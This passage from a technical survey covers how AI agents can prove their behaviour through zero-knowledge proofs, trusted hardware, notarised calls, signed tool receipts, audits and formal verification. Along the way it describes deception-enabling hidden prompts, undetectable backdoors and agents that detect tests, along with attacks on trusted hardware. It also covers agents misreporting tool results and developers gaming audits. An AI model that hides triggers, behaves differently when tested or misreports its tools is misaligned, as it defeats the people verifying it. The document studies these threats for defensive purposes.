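Hidden instructions are a further problem, because many controlling programs are general-purpose. The same program can negotiate honestly when given one prompt and deceive when given another. BAID's settings hash covers behavioural rules that the owner puts in the settings file, but not instructions that arrive later in a message or that the program reads from a database.

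Memory works much the same way. BAID's recursive proofs carry a hash of the agent's state from turn to turn, so the operator cannot change the memory undetected between proved turns. But the supplier sees only the hash. If the task began with a stored note telling the agent to promise repeat orders and never place them, every proof would still be valid. Zhou's certificates leave out memory because it changes with every conversation, and rely instead on a separate log of interactions. Alternatively, the buyer could commit to a prompt and starting memory that someone the supplier trusts has read and approved, then prove that the task began with them.

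Zhou states as a theorem that when a chain of agents shares a task, an unverifiable agent inside the chain prevents anyone from verifying the chain's behaviour end to end beyond that agent. For example, if the buyer's agent gets its market price from an unproved research agent, zkTLS can show what the research agent replied but not how it reached the price.

### A second agent without proofs

A proof about one program doesn't rule out other programs acting for the buyer. The manufacturer could let a registered agent negotiate with full proofs while a second script uses the company's password to cancel the order. The agent's registered identity and proofs would still be genuine.

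The second program could also decide on every offer and pass its decisions to the registered agent as ordinary user requests. The registered agent would then provide a proof for each message, even though the unproved program was conducting the negotiation. To prevent this, the proved statement would have to restrict the inputs, for instance to the supplier's messages, the committed prompt and authenticated data. A BAID proof that hides its private inputs doesn't establish such a restriction.

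A verifier that controls an action can require a proof before the action goes through. *Atomic ZK-Proof-Gated Settlement for x402 Agent Payments* describes an escrow for x402, a protocol agents use to pay for online services. The escrow pays for a model call only if a proof shows that a specified circuit produced the result. The supplier could similarly accept an order or cancellation only if it comes with a proof from the registered program that is tied to that request. The second script could then no longer cancel the valve order with its password alone.

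The gate can use the registry to check which program is current, who owns it and whether the owner has withdrawn it. But the registry lists only registered agents, so it can't reveal a private script, and an entry doesn't show that a program is safe or honest.

A gate also can't stop the buyer from running the registered agent repeatedly in private and submitting only the result it prefers. The supplier can make this harder by allowing one submission per request and setting a short deadline, but a buyer that can predict the request can still start those runs before it arrives.

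## When do trusted hardware, repeated computation or signed records serve better?

The buyer could also convince the supplier without a zero-knowledge proof. It could run its agent on hardware that certifies which program is running, let someone else repeat the computation, or supply records that a trusted party has signed. These methods usually take much less computation than proving a model's computation, but the supplier must trust someone or accept weaker evidence.

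| Method | Whom the verifier must trust | What stays hidden | Cost | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | the proof system, its software and any trusted setup | the whole witness | milliseconds for a spending limit; about 72 times normal GPU time for a large model | the stated computation gives the stated result |
| Trusted hardware | the chip maker and anyone with access to the machine | data and program, from the machine's operator | up to about 1.3 times a normal run | a genuine chip loaded a particular program |
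| Re-execution | whoever repeats the run | nothing, from whoever repeats the run | one extra run per checker | another run gave the same or a similar output |
| Zhou's output-match proof | the service that repeats the run | both texts, from the verifier | an extra run plus 0.2 to 0.75 seconds | two texts match closely enough |
| Sampled proof by Anchuri and colleagues | no third party, but some cheating goes undetected | only what the check doesn't open | 5.8 milliseconds to commit; a 3.4 MB proof | a random part of the calculation fits the committed model |
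| Notarised connection, as in *VET Your Agent* | the notary and the model's provider | chosen parts of the exchange | 1.2 to 7.9 times a direct call | a named service sent this reply |
| Basu's tool receipts | whoever holds the signing key | tool results, apart from a few recorded facts | about 12 milliseconds | the agent's claims agree with recorded tool results |

### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware can run a model's normal floating-point software, so the buyer doesn't need an integer version. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that protects both the processor and the graphics chips. An agent could use such a system as follows:

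1. The operator packages the agent's software and starts it in a protected virtual machine. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with keys that the operator's own system never has.
2. The hardware computes a hash of the software as it loads, called a measurement.
3. The chip signs the measurement with a built-in key, and the chip maker's certificates vouch for that key. The graphics chip issues a report of its own.
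4. The verifier checks both reports and compares the measurement with that of the program it expects.

The program can link later offers to the attestation by creating a signing key inside the protected memory and including the public half in the signed report. The supplier can then check that each offer came from that program.

*VET Your Agent* estimates that this takes 1 to 1.3 times as long as an ordinary run. The buyer can also keep its €95,000 limit in the prompt, because the supplier needs only the attestation and the offer. According to *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026), all three major cloud providers offer AMD's version of the technology.

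The measurement, like BAID's program hash, doesn't cover tools that the agent acquires later, as Zhou points out. The supplier therefore has to know that the measured program won't add any.

The supplier must also trust the chip maker, because anyone who controls its certificates could vouch for a fake chip. The chip's own secrets must not leak either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret used to derive attestation keys on one generation of AMD server processors. With it, an attacker can sign reports that appear to come from a fully updated machine.

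Physical access makes other attacks possible. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains how two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, place a small device between a computer's memory modules and their slots. Both work because current server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way. If a program writes a 0 or a 1 to one address for each binary digit of a secret key, an observer sees only two different encrypted values and can work out the pattern of digits. TEE.fail used such leaks to extract an Intel key that attestation depends on.

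A fix would require changes to the processor's encryption hardware. An earlier Intel design for consumer machines varied the encryption on every write and resisted these attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance. *TEE Anchor* therefore calls waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic.

This is a serious problem for the supplier if the buyer owns the machine, because the buyer can open the case. A machine in a cloud provider's data centre is safer, but the supplier has to trust the provider's staff not to help the buyer, and the buyer has to trust them with its secrets. With a zero-knowledge proof, it doesn't matter who has access to the machine. Trusted hardware is probably the better choice when both sides trust the company that looks after the machine, and the model is too large or the prompt too long to prove. The Proof Gateway's design uses both methods by binding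 an attestation to a predicate proof.

### Running the computation again

An auditor could check an offer by running the same model on the same conversation and comparing the outputs. The auditor would need the model and the prompt, so the buyer would have to trust the auditor with the €95,000 limit. If nothing is secret, several parties can repeat the run and accept the majority's answer, but each must do the full computation.

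Anchuri and colleagues give a method for a verifier to find out which of two servers is right when their results differ, without repeating the whole computation. It requires at least one server to be honest. The servers compare their intermediate results at the halfway point. If these match, the dispute is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. Repeating this on the disputed half narrows a billion steps to one in about 30 rounds, and the verifier computes that step itself.

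Both methods depend on an honest rerun giving the same output, but rounding differences often prevent this with language models. Zhou tested this by repeatedly sending the same prompts to nine models from seven providers, at the setting meant to remove random choice. The main measure, CharMatch, is the share of positions at which two texts have the same character. Repeated outputs averaged 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 but 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. Outputs from different models averaged 0.114, so for some models an honest rerun looks much like output from a substituted model.

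CharMatch is also a poor test of whether two offers mean the same thing. "We accept" and "We can accept" score only 0.23, because the extra word shifts all the later letters. "We offer €80,000" and "We offer €30,000" score 0.94.

Choosing a threshold is also hard. Zhou uses 0.98 for code and 0.10 for prose. The average for different models is 0.114, which is above the prose threshold, so the wrong model could often pass. Zhou mistakenly states that this average is well below even the lower threshold. Zhou also calculates that a threshold of 0.146 separates the tested models best.

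Repeating the test on many prompts gives stronger evidence. If a substituted model failed the comparison on 9% of prompts, it would pass 50 independent tests only about 0.9% of the time, so 50 passes rule out a failure rate above 9% with about 99% confidence. Zhou also fine-tuned three open models to contain hidden backdoors, and reruns detected the changed models about 99% of the time. The guarantee from repeated tests applies only to prompts like those tested, so tests on small orders could miss a dishonest buyer who changes the model's behaviour only for large ones.

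### Proving only that two outputs match

In the same paper, from March 2026, Zhou proposes a way to compare a model's original output with a rerun without showing the verifier either text. A replay service that the verifier trusts runs the model again. The prover then proves with a zero-knowledge SNARK that the two outputs' CharMatch score is above the threshold.

The circuit only compares characters and doesn't contain the model, so it needs 19,238 equations for texts of 1,024 characters. Proving took 174 milliseconds at that length and 750 milliseconds at 4,096 characters. Verification took 1.3 milliseconds in both cases.

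Zhou acknowledges the proof doesn't show that the declared model produced the second text. A prover that controlled both texts could use the same one twice and get a perfect match. The supplier would therefore need some link to the replay service, such as a signed commitment to the service's output that the proof refers to. The service also sees the buyer's prompt, so the method hides the conversation only from the supplier.

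Zhou ties each proof to one chosen verifier, so nobody can pass it on as evidence. This suits a private audit, but the supplier couldn't use the proof to convince its own auditor.

Zhou reports that this is about 690 times faster than BAID. For this comparison, Zhou assumes that BAID proves the whole model's computation, which BAID's specified protocol doesn't do. The comparison also leaves out the time for the rerun.

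*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) uses two servers that must not collude, so the client doesn't need one trusted service. Neither server learns the client's prompt, and the client can verify the answer. A client can use a 70-billion-parameter model with 179 MB of local storage instead of 140 GB. The buyer could use this method to rent computing power without revealing its limit to the servers. But the check is designed for the client that sent the prompt, so it wouldn't by itself convince the supplier.

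### Checking a random path through the model

Anchuri and colleagues, a team that includes researchers from the blockchain company Offchain Labs, proposed a much faster kind of inference proof in March 2026. It checks a small random part of the calculation:

1. The model's developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights.
2. The prover runs the model, commits to all the intermediate values and sends the output.
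3. The verifier picks a random path from the output back to the input, passing through one unit in each layer.
4. The prover reveals the weights and values that feed into each unit on the path, and the verifier recalculates those units.

For example, suppose a unit multiplies its inputs, 3 and 4, by the weights 2 and −1, then adds the products. The sum should be 2, so the check fails if the prover committed to 5.

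On Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, the prover took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the intermediate values, apparently for a text of only 64 tokens. zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a full proof on the same machine. Verification took 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM, but the proof was about 3.4 megabytes, compared with zkLLM's 183 kilobytes.

This method is faster, but it gives the verifier a much weaker guarantee. The formal security argument covers only a provider that runs a different model and honestly commits to that model's intermediate values. It relies on the assumption that models with clearly different outputs also differ in many places internally. The experiments support this assumption for the models tested. For instance, Llama-2-7B and its chat version have similar weights but differed measurably in every block.

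A prover that invents intermediate values has more freedom. Anchuri and colleagues tried several such attacks, including one that swapped the most and least likely tokens, and none succeeded. But they point out that a prover can change a single unit in a layer of N units, which one random path would catch with probability at most 1/N. For instance, a dishonest buyer could falsify only the output score of one wrong token, where a random path would seldom start. They leave full soundness for language models as an open problem.

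Arbitrum Foundation's *The agent economy has a verification problem* claims that faking consistent values gets "exponentially harder" as the network grows. The foundation supports a blockchain that Offchain Labs developed, so it has an interest in the idea. The 1/N limit contradicts the claim for this kind of attack, because a single change is harder to find in a wider layer.

With layers of 4,096 units, the supplier would need about 2,800 random paths for an even chance of finding one changed unit. If each path needed its own 3.4-megabyte proof, the proofs would total nearly 10 gigabytes. Penalties don't solve the problem either, because a buyer that could gain €5,000 by cheating, with a 1 in 4,096 chance of detection, would still profit on average unless the fine was more than €20 million.

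The method is better suited to auditing a provider that might replace an expensive model with a cheaper one across many requests. Like Sable, it reveals some of the weights, so it works best for models whose weights are already public.

### Notarised replies from commercial models

*VET Your Agent* (December 2025) addresses agents whose operators rent a commercial model and so can't prove its computation. It assumes that the model provider is trustworthy and that the agent's host is the party likely to cheat. This concern is realistic, since the paper cites developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

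VET gives each agent an identity document that lists its model, its tools and the method for verifying each. A hash of the document serves as the agent's identifier. The host supplies evidence for every step, and the verifier checks that the steps fit together. Components can use different methods, but an attacker who can defeat any one of those methods can compromise the whole record.

VET uses notarised connections through TLSNotary for model calls that contain secrets, such as private prompts and passwords. When the data is public, such as market prices, it can send the request through a proxy on trusted hardware, which is faster but handles the unencrypted text.

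Tests with short messages on five commercial models gave these results:

| Model | Hardware proxy | Notary, first message | Notary, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.05× | 1.51× | 3.35× |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.09× | 1.37× | 3.67× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.02× | 1.16× | 1.93× |
| Mistral 3B | 1.00× | 1.77× | 7.89× |
| Mistral 8B | 1.18× | 1.77× | 6.70× |

The overhead stated in the abstract, typically under three times a direct call, is accurate for the first message, but four of the five models exceeded it by the 32nd. The delay grows because each request resends the whole conversation, and the notary's work depends on the amount of text. Summarising earlier messages would help. The test requests were only 500 bytes, so an agent with long instructions would probably start with a higher overhead.

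Even the slowest notarised calls took less than nine seconds on average, which is acceptable for a valve order. In a demonstration with a trading agent, each notarised decision took 5.8 seconds, compared with 4.2 seconds through the hardware proxy.

VET can show the supplier that a particular reply came from, for example, Anthropic's service. As with BAID, the supplier still has to trust the provider not to substitute another model. Anyone who stole the notary's signing key could also forge records. Running the notary on trusted hardware reduces this risk, though it added about 12% to the time for a 32-message session.

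The host can still withhold replies it dislikes. VET also doesn't yet prevent the host from presenting an old proof as new, but including a nonce in each request, as the Proof Gateway does, would prevent this.

### Signed records

Basu's *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (March 2026) deals with a different failure, in which an agent misreports what its tools returned. The software around the model runs each tool call and creates a receipt with the tool's name, the time, hashes of the input and output, the number of results and a few important facts. It then adds a tag computed with a secret key that the model never receives.

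The model labels each claim in its answer, for example as a direct result or an inference, and names the relevant receipt. A checker compares the claim with the receipt. If the model reports five emails and the receipt lists three, the checker flags the claim.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 artificial scenarios in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. It reportedly caught 91% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean answers, adding about 12 milliseconds per response. Asking the model twice and comparing its answers caught 45%.

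The 91% figure doesn't match the detailed results. Detection rates for the six kinds of error range from 78.4% to 94.2%, and because each kind appears equally often, the overall rate should be their average, 87%. The system also missed 5.8% of invented tool calls, which is odd because looking up the receipt should expose all of them. Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler than the planted ones.

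Basu argues that users of a personal assistant rarely worry that its model has been swapped and care more about whether what it tells them is true. Proofs also require powerful hardware, whereas receipts work on any machine. This is a good argument for receipts when the user controls the software that issues them, because the main risk is then an unintentional error by the model.

The argument doesn't carry over to the valve negotiation. The buyer's software holds the secret key, so the buyer could sign a receipt for a tool result it made up. Giving the supplier the key wouldn't help because anyone who can check a tag can also forge one, as with TLS. The tag in the published format also doesn't cover the number of results or the extracted facts, although Basu says that changing the number would invalidate the tag.

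Even within one organisation, receipts can't show that a tool's data was correct or that the agent reasoned well from it, and they may not reveal a misleading paraphrase. The system also depends partly on the model labelling its claims honestly. Models followed the labelling instructions in only 85% to 92% of cases, and the checker treats unlabelled answers as unsupported.

Public-key signatures are more useful between companies, because anyone can check them without being able to forge them. Zhou proposes a hash-linked log, like the Proof Gateway's, in which both agents sign a hash of each message. If the buyer later denied promising a second order, the supplier could produce the original message and show that it matched the signed hash. Logging takes less than a millisecond per message and gives the supplier evidence for a court, which a proof about the buyer's model wouldn't provide.

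A signature may even be enough for the question about the budget. The buyer's bank could sign the statement "This company can pay €80,000", and the supplier would only need to trust the bank. A zero-knowledge proof is more useful when the bank can't answer every question as it comes up, or when the buyer doesn't want the bank to know about the negotiation.

The two methods also work together. Zhou describes certificates with BBS+ signatures, which let an issuer sign a list of facts once. The agent can then reveal some of them and prove conditions about others, such as a minimum level of authority, without contacting the issuer. In Zhou's tests, making a proof took 14.7 milliseconds and checking it took 13.8, compared with about 0.1 milliseconds to check an ordinary certificate that reveals everything.

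## Can an agent prove how it would behave in cases that have not arisen?

The supplier's third doubt concerns an order that nobody has placed yet. An inference proof, an attestation or a signed log can show what the buyer's agent did in a past conversation. The supplier also wants to know what the agent will do if the first batch arrives by 1 March. The buyer could try to prove any of three claims, each stronger than the one before:

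- The agent behaved well in one run, such as a rehearsal in which it was told of an on-time delivery and placed the second order.
- The agent passed a stated set of tests, such as 300 simulated deliveries.
- The agent behaves well on every input in a class, such as every delivery date up to 1 March, whatever else the message contains.

Only the last claim fully covers the supplier's case. Even then, the buyer must still be running the same program in March.

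### Proving a test score

A developer can prove a score without revealing its model by making an inference proof for every test. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built a general tool for this, which works as follows:

1. The developer converts the model into a circuit and publishes a hash of the weights.
2. It runs the model on each test and proves each answer. Every proof refers to the same hash.
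3. It publishes the proofs as a bundle, or makes one further proof that they are all valid and add up to the stated score.
4. A customer who later receives an answer from the model can demand an inference proof with the same hash.

The bundle takes less computation, but it reveals every answer, and a competitor could use the answers to train a copy of the model. The further proof can hide everything except the score.

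Proving was slow in 2024. A small image classifier with 19,800 parameters took 3.1 seconds per proof, but a language model with only 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds and needed a 219 GB proving key. Each of those proofs covered a single token, so 300 tests with one-token answers would have taken more than nine days. Newer inference proofs have changed this. At the speed and price that Solberg reports for Sable, 300 tests of 4,096 tokens each would take under eight hours and cost about $19, for a model with 32 billion parameters. (Sable does reveal some of the weights.)

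The scoring also has to be a computation, so it can't easily cover questions of judgement. As South and colleagues put it, a proved score is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

### Auditing hidden data and live decisions

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, which lets an auditor ask questions about the training data as well as the model. The developer commits to both and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can then send any function of the data and weights, and the developer returns the result with a proof that it computed the function correctly.

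The researchers tried this on a small recommender system for films and on image classifiers from the MobileNet family:

| Audit | Question | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship, to within 5 percentage points | Where does a given film rank among the others? | $0.42 |
| Censorship, to within 1 percentage point | The same | $10.59 |
| Copyright or demographics | Does any of 1,020 training images resemble a protected one, or which groups do they show? | $108 |
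| Counterfactual | How would recommendations change if the inputs or training settings had been different? | $8,456 |

The more precise censorship audit needs 14,979 samples instead of 600, because each halving of the margin of error requires four times as many samples. The counterfactual audit takes a lot of computation because the developer has to prove the training twice.

A developer that passes an audit might then serve customers with a different model. Attaching an inference proof to every answer would expose the switch, but this would take a lot of computation. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) describes a way that takes less computation, for models that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. It measures fairness as the gap between two groups' approval rates.

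First, the provider commits to its model and proves that the gap is small on a dataset of its choice. Later, each client it serves sends the auditor a hash of the client's query and the answer. This takes about a quarter of a second and reveals neither the query nor the answer. Finally, the provider proves that the gap was small across all the recorded queries. For a random sample of those queries, it also proves that the committed model gave the recorded answer and that the record matches the client's hash.

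If the provider's cheating changed the measured gap by ε and the auditor samples ν queries from each group, the cheating goes undetected with probability at most (1 − ε/2)^ν. For a change of one percentage point and 3,800 queries per group, that bound is about 5 in a billion. (One passage gives this figure for 1,000 queries per group, but the formula gives about 0.7% for that number.) The sample doesn't have to grow with the number of clients. With 7,600 sampled queries, the audit took about 5,000 seconds on a laptop for logistic regression, a very simple model. For a neural network with 42.5 million parameters, Franzese and colleagues estimate 9.7 seconds per query.

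A similar audit could establish how often the manufacturer's agent had kept its promises to real suppliers. This would be better evidence than a rehearsal, because it would cover decisions with real money at stake. But OATH assumes that the provider cannot create fake clients, and a manufacturer could set up a few shell companies and treat them well.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) cites ZkAudit and OATH as evidence that privacy and verification are compatible when an ordinary computation can carry out the audit.

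### How much a passed test implies

Passed tests give some evidence about new cases if the auditor draws the tests at random after the developer has committed to the model. If a fault affects a fraction p of cases, the probability that n tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 tests, that probability is about 5% for a fault in 1% of cases and about 97% for a fault in 0.01% of cases. The auditor would need about 30,000 tests to reduce the chance of missing the rarer fault to 5%. If an agent handles 100,000 orders a year, that fault would affect about ten of them.

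The order of events matters because a developer that knows the tests in advance can prepare for them. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed that such a developer could prove more than 99% accuracy on the audit data with a model that scored below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. The proof is still valid, because the model did get the higher score on the audit data. They examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, often because the scheme allowed public test data or did not specify when the developer would see the tests.

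Their remedy is a protocol in which the developer first commits to its model, the auditor then draws fresh tests, and the developer then proves its score. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5%. It draws 10,000 tests and accepts up to 7% errors to allow for chance. A model with a true error rate above 9% then passes with probability below 0.1%, by a standard bound of 2e^(−2nδ²), where n is the number of tests and δ is the allowance of 0.02. At Sable's speed, 10,000 long tests would take about eleven days on one graphics card. The developer has then seen the tests, so the auditor needs new ones for the next model.

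The auditor also has to count how many times a developer submits a model. If a faulty model has a 5% chance of passing, a developer that submits it 20 times against separately drawn tests has a 64% chance of passing at least once.

These calculations assume that the tests resemble the cases the agent will meet. That may not be true if the other side looks for messages that make the agent fail.

An agent might also recognise that it is being tested. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) mentions the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which the engine software detected laboratory tests and changed the car's performance. A cryptographic commitment to that software would not have exposed the fraud, because the same software ran in the laboratory and on the road. The auditor needs to use tests that look like real traffic, or to audit real traffic,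 as in OATH.

### Faults that tests cannot find

Some faults are so rare that no realistic number of tests would reveal them. For example, the buyer's model might place the second order unless the delivery note contains a particular 128-bit code, which a random test would contain with probability 1 in 2¹²⁸. This kind of hidden trigger is called a backdoor.

An auditor may be unable to find the trigger however cleverly it chooses its tests. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their construction, the altered model behaves normally unless part of the input is a valid digital signature on the rest. The person who planted the backdoor can sign any input, but an auditor would have to forge a signature to find a triggering input just by querying the model. Forgery is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure.

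Access to the weights would expose a signature check added this crudely. However, the same researchers described backdoors for some simple kinds of model that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, even someone with the weights and the training data could not detect. Their theorems establish that such models can exist, not that any commercial agent is one. They do mean that a model could pass any number of tests perfectly and still break its promise on command.

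### Proofs of training

If tests can't rule out a backdoor, the supplier might ask for proof of how the developer trained the model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers first defined such proofs and measured which parts of training took the most computation to prove. Later systems such as Kaizen combine proofs across many training steps. In ZkAudit, proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. Proving a whole training run cost as little as $282, with accuracy within 1% of ordinary training, but the models were far smaller than the ones that run agents.

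A proof of training shows that a certain procedure turned the committed data into the committed weights, so nobody edited the weights afterwards. Together with an audit of the data, it can also show that the developer left out certain material. But the developer chooses the data, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit does not protect against data manipulation.

Proving that a model was trained on the stated data with the stated procedure may not rule out tampering. In one of the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker follows the training procedure faithfully on the given data and tampers only with its random choices. A proof of training that lets the developer pick those choices would still be valid. ZkAudit removes one such opportunity by taking the order of the training examples from a public source of randomness.

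Even without tampering, nobody can yet predict from a training procedure how a large language model will act in a new negotiation. Proofs of training are more directly useful for properties of the procedure itself, such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the model. Luck and colleagues point out that even this guarantee depends on assumptions about the data. They suggest that each person could sign their own record, so that the developer could prove where the data came from.

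In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the most recent system for language models, the developer proves that the committed model reaches a stated objective on data that the auditor chooses. This establishes a test result and doesn't cover the training process, even though "PoT" stands for proof of training.

The supplier would also have to connect the separate proofs to show that the model giving the answers is the one that was trained and tested. Balan and colleagues found in 2025 that nobody had yet built a complete chain of proofs from raw data to a model's answer.

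### Proving a property of every input

If a class of inputs is small, the buyer can test every input. A reorder rule whose only input is the delivery date has 365 possible inputs in a year, and a zkVM could prove the output for each one. A rule that reads a message of 1,000 characters has far too many possible inputs to test one by one, so the buyer needs a mathematical argument that covers them all.

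Formal verification is the usual way to construct such an argument. A verification tool describes the program as a list of logical conditions, adds the condition that it breaks its promise, and tries to show that the conditions contradict each other. Suppose T means that the batch is on time, F that the program has set an internal flag, and O that it has placed the second order. The conditions are:

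- "not T, or F", because the program sets the flag when the batch is on time
- "not F, or O", because the program places the order when the flag is set
- "T" and "not O", which describe a broken promise

A method called resolution combines two conditions by cancelling a statement that appears in one and is negated in the other. "Not T, or F" and "T" give "F", which combines with "not F, or O" to give "O". But "O" contradicts the condition "not O", so no input can make the program break its promise.

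Reading this argument reveals how the program works. In *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge*, Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues (2022) showed how to prove that you have such an argument without revealing it. They represent each condition as a polynomial, so each resolution step becomes an equation between polynomials that the verifier can check at random points. The verifier learns the size of the argument but not its steps. They applied this method to standard verification problems, including some about Linux drivers. Two later systems support richer arguments. ZKSMT (Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, 2024) handles conditions that include arithmetic, and zkPi (Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh, 2024) handles proofs written for the proof assistant Lean.

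The supplier must also know that the hidden conditions describe the program the buyer committed to. Otherwise the buyer could prove something about a different, well-behaved program, so the proof must cover the translation from the program to the conditions. The promise must be public and exact, for example that every delivery date up to 1 March leads to an order for 10,000 valves at €80,000.

### Why large models are harder

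According to *Toward Web 4.0*, people can formally verify a rule-based bot, but a language model with 13 billion parameters is beyond current proof systems. One reason is the number of cases a verifier may have to consider. A common type of unit in neural networks passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so the verifier may have to consider both possibilities for each unit. With 300 such units, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Verification tools can discard most combinations without examining each one, but no known method works efficiently for all large networks.

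It is also hard to write down what the model should do. If the news of the delivery arrives in an email, the buyer would need to define exactly which texts report an on-time delivery. And the claim may be false. Dziemian and colleagues found successful prompt injections against all 13 models they tested, so a claim that any of those models obeys its principal on every input could not be proved.

Researchers have had some success with narrower properties. FairProof, a system that Franzese and colleagues compare with their own, proves for each decision that the model treats similar people similarly. It took about four minutes per query for a network with only 130 parameters. *FairZK* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) produced a proof for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. It derives limits on unfairness and proves them using quantities such as the spectral norm of a layer's weights,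 which is the most the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. This avoids proving the model's answers one at a time.

Limits of this kind can be far above the true value. If each of ten layers can at most double a difference, the simple limit for the whole network is a factor of 1,024, even if the network never amplifies a difference by nearly that much. The method might therefore fail to prove that a fair model is fair. Zhang and Dong report tighter limits than earlier work, but whether an agent keeps its promises can't be reduced to a number in the way that fairness can.

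### A small program around the model

The buyer may be able to avoid proving anything about its language model. The model could handle the negotiation while a small program, called a wrapper, controlled the second order. The wrapper would read the delivery date from the carrier's signed record and place the order if the date was on or before 1 March, regardless of what the model wrote. The formal proof could then treat the model's output as an arbitrary input, so it would still hold even if the model had a backdoor or had been manipulated by a prompt injection.

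As with the Proof Gateway, this works only for rules that a short program can express, and only if the model has no other way to place or cancel orders.

A wrapper that blocks actions is easier to build than one that guarantees them. A spending cap holds even if the machine crashes, because no order goes out. A promised order goes out only if the machine is running, the account holds enough money and the network delivers the message, and a proof about the program's output does not establish any of these conditions.

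If the rule contains nothing secret, the buyer can publish it and let the supplier check it directly, which is simpler than a zero-knowledge proof. Hiding the rule makes sense if it also contains a secret, such as the highest price the buyer would accept for an urgent order. A zero-knowledge proof could then let the supplier verify the promise about 1 March without learning that price.

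## What if checking the claim needs a human judgement, an experiment or the web?

The buyer's reorder rule depends on whether the valves arrived by 1 March, which no program can work out by calculation. The wrapper has to take the date from the carrier's record. Cryptographers call an outside source like this an oracle, and a computation that consults one an oracle-aided computation. The computation can query the oracle and use the answer, but it cannot reproduce the process that produced the answer. An oracle might be a database, a website, a laboratory test or a person.

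The delivery date isn't secret, so the supplier can ask the carrier. Checking is much harder when asking the question would reveal the secret. Chiesa and colleagues examined this problem in October 2026. In one of their examples, a company's AI system has designed a molecule that might become a drug. A prospective partner wants evidence that the molecule works and isn't toxic. The partner could test a sample, but it could also analyse the sample to find the molecule's structure, which is the company's trade secret.

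Their other example is an employee who has to be fit to work at heights. The employer needs to know whether the employee is fit, but a doctor has to judge that from medical records the employee shouldn't have to hand over.

In both cases, the claim has the form "there is a w for which Dᶠ(x, w) = 1", where x is the public claim and w is the secret witness, such as the molecule's structure. D is the checking procedure, which queries the oracle f and returns 1 if the check passes. The public claim must also identify the secret object, for instance through a cryptographic commitment to the structure. Otherwise the company could produce the proof using a well-known harmless compound that passes the toxicity test.

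### An oracle has no circuit

The general method of Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson doesn't solve the problem because, like modern proof systems, it starts by translating the computation into a puzzle or a set of equations. According to Rosulek's *Must you know the code of f to securely compute f?*, protocols for computing on several parties' secret inputs usually start the same way, by writing the function as a circuit. Nobody can write a circuit for a toxicity test. The company could prove that it processed the test results correctly even if it had invented them.

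Most earlier research on proofs with oracles (outside sources of answers, such as human experts) was about efficiency. In AI safety, a person may want to check a long piece of work by an AI system while asking human experts only a few questions. In 2025, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no protocol can do this for every computation that uses an oracle. A single false answer can change the result, and a verifier that asks only a few questions will probably miss it.

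Chiesa and colleagues therefore dropped the demand for fast verification. They asked whether privacy was possible if the verifier could take as long as the computation itself, or considerably longer, since an employer or business partner might accept a slow check that kept the data private.

### The impossibility theorem

They proved that it isn't possible in general. For at least one oracle-aided computation, no protocol is complete, sound and private, even if privacy only means witness hiding, which is weaker than zero knowledge. Witness hiding lets the verifier learn something about the secret, but the verifier must not be able to recover the whole secret or find another one that would pass the same check. For example, a protocol that revealed half of the molecule could still be witness hiding if the other half remained too hard to find.

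The theorem applies to a random oracle, which gives a random answer to each new question and repeats that answer if someone asks again. It covers verifiers and honest provers whose running time is any polynomial in the length of the original computation, and it assumes soundness only against cheats with realistic computing power. The theorem also rules out zero knowledge, which would imply witness hiding here because nobody can feasibly find the secret from the public claim alone.

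### Eight molecules and three tests

A small table is enough to show the argument. Suppose there are eight possible molecules and three tests, and each result is as random as a coin flip. The company claims that at least one molecule passes all three tests. Any given molecule does so with probability 1/8, so the probability that none does is (7/8)⁸, or about 0.34. This is one such table:

| Molecule | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
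|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | fail | pass |
| B | fail | fail | pass |
| C | pass | pass | fail |
| D | fail | pass | fail |
| E | fail | pass | pass |
| F | pass | fail | fail |
| G | fail | fail | fail |
| H | pass | pass | fail |

The company's claim is false, but it can try to cheat as follows:

1. It picks a molecule at random, say E.
2. It runs the honest prover's software with E as the secret.
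3. Whenever the software asks the laboratory about E, the company changes the answer to "pass". It passes on all other answers unchanged.

The software then sends the partner exactly the messages it would send if E really passed every test.

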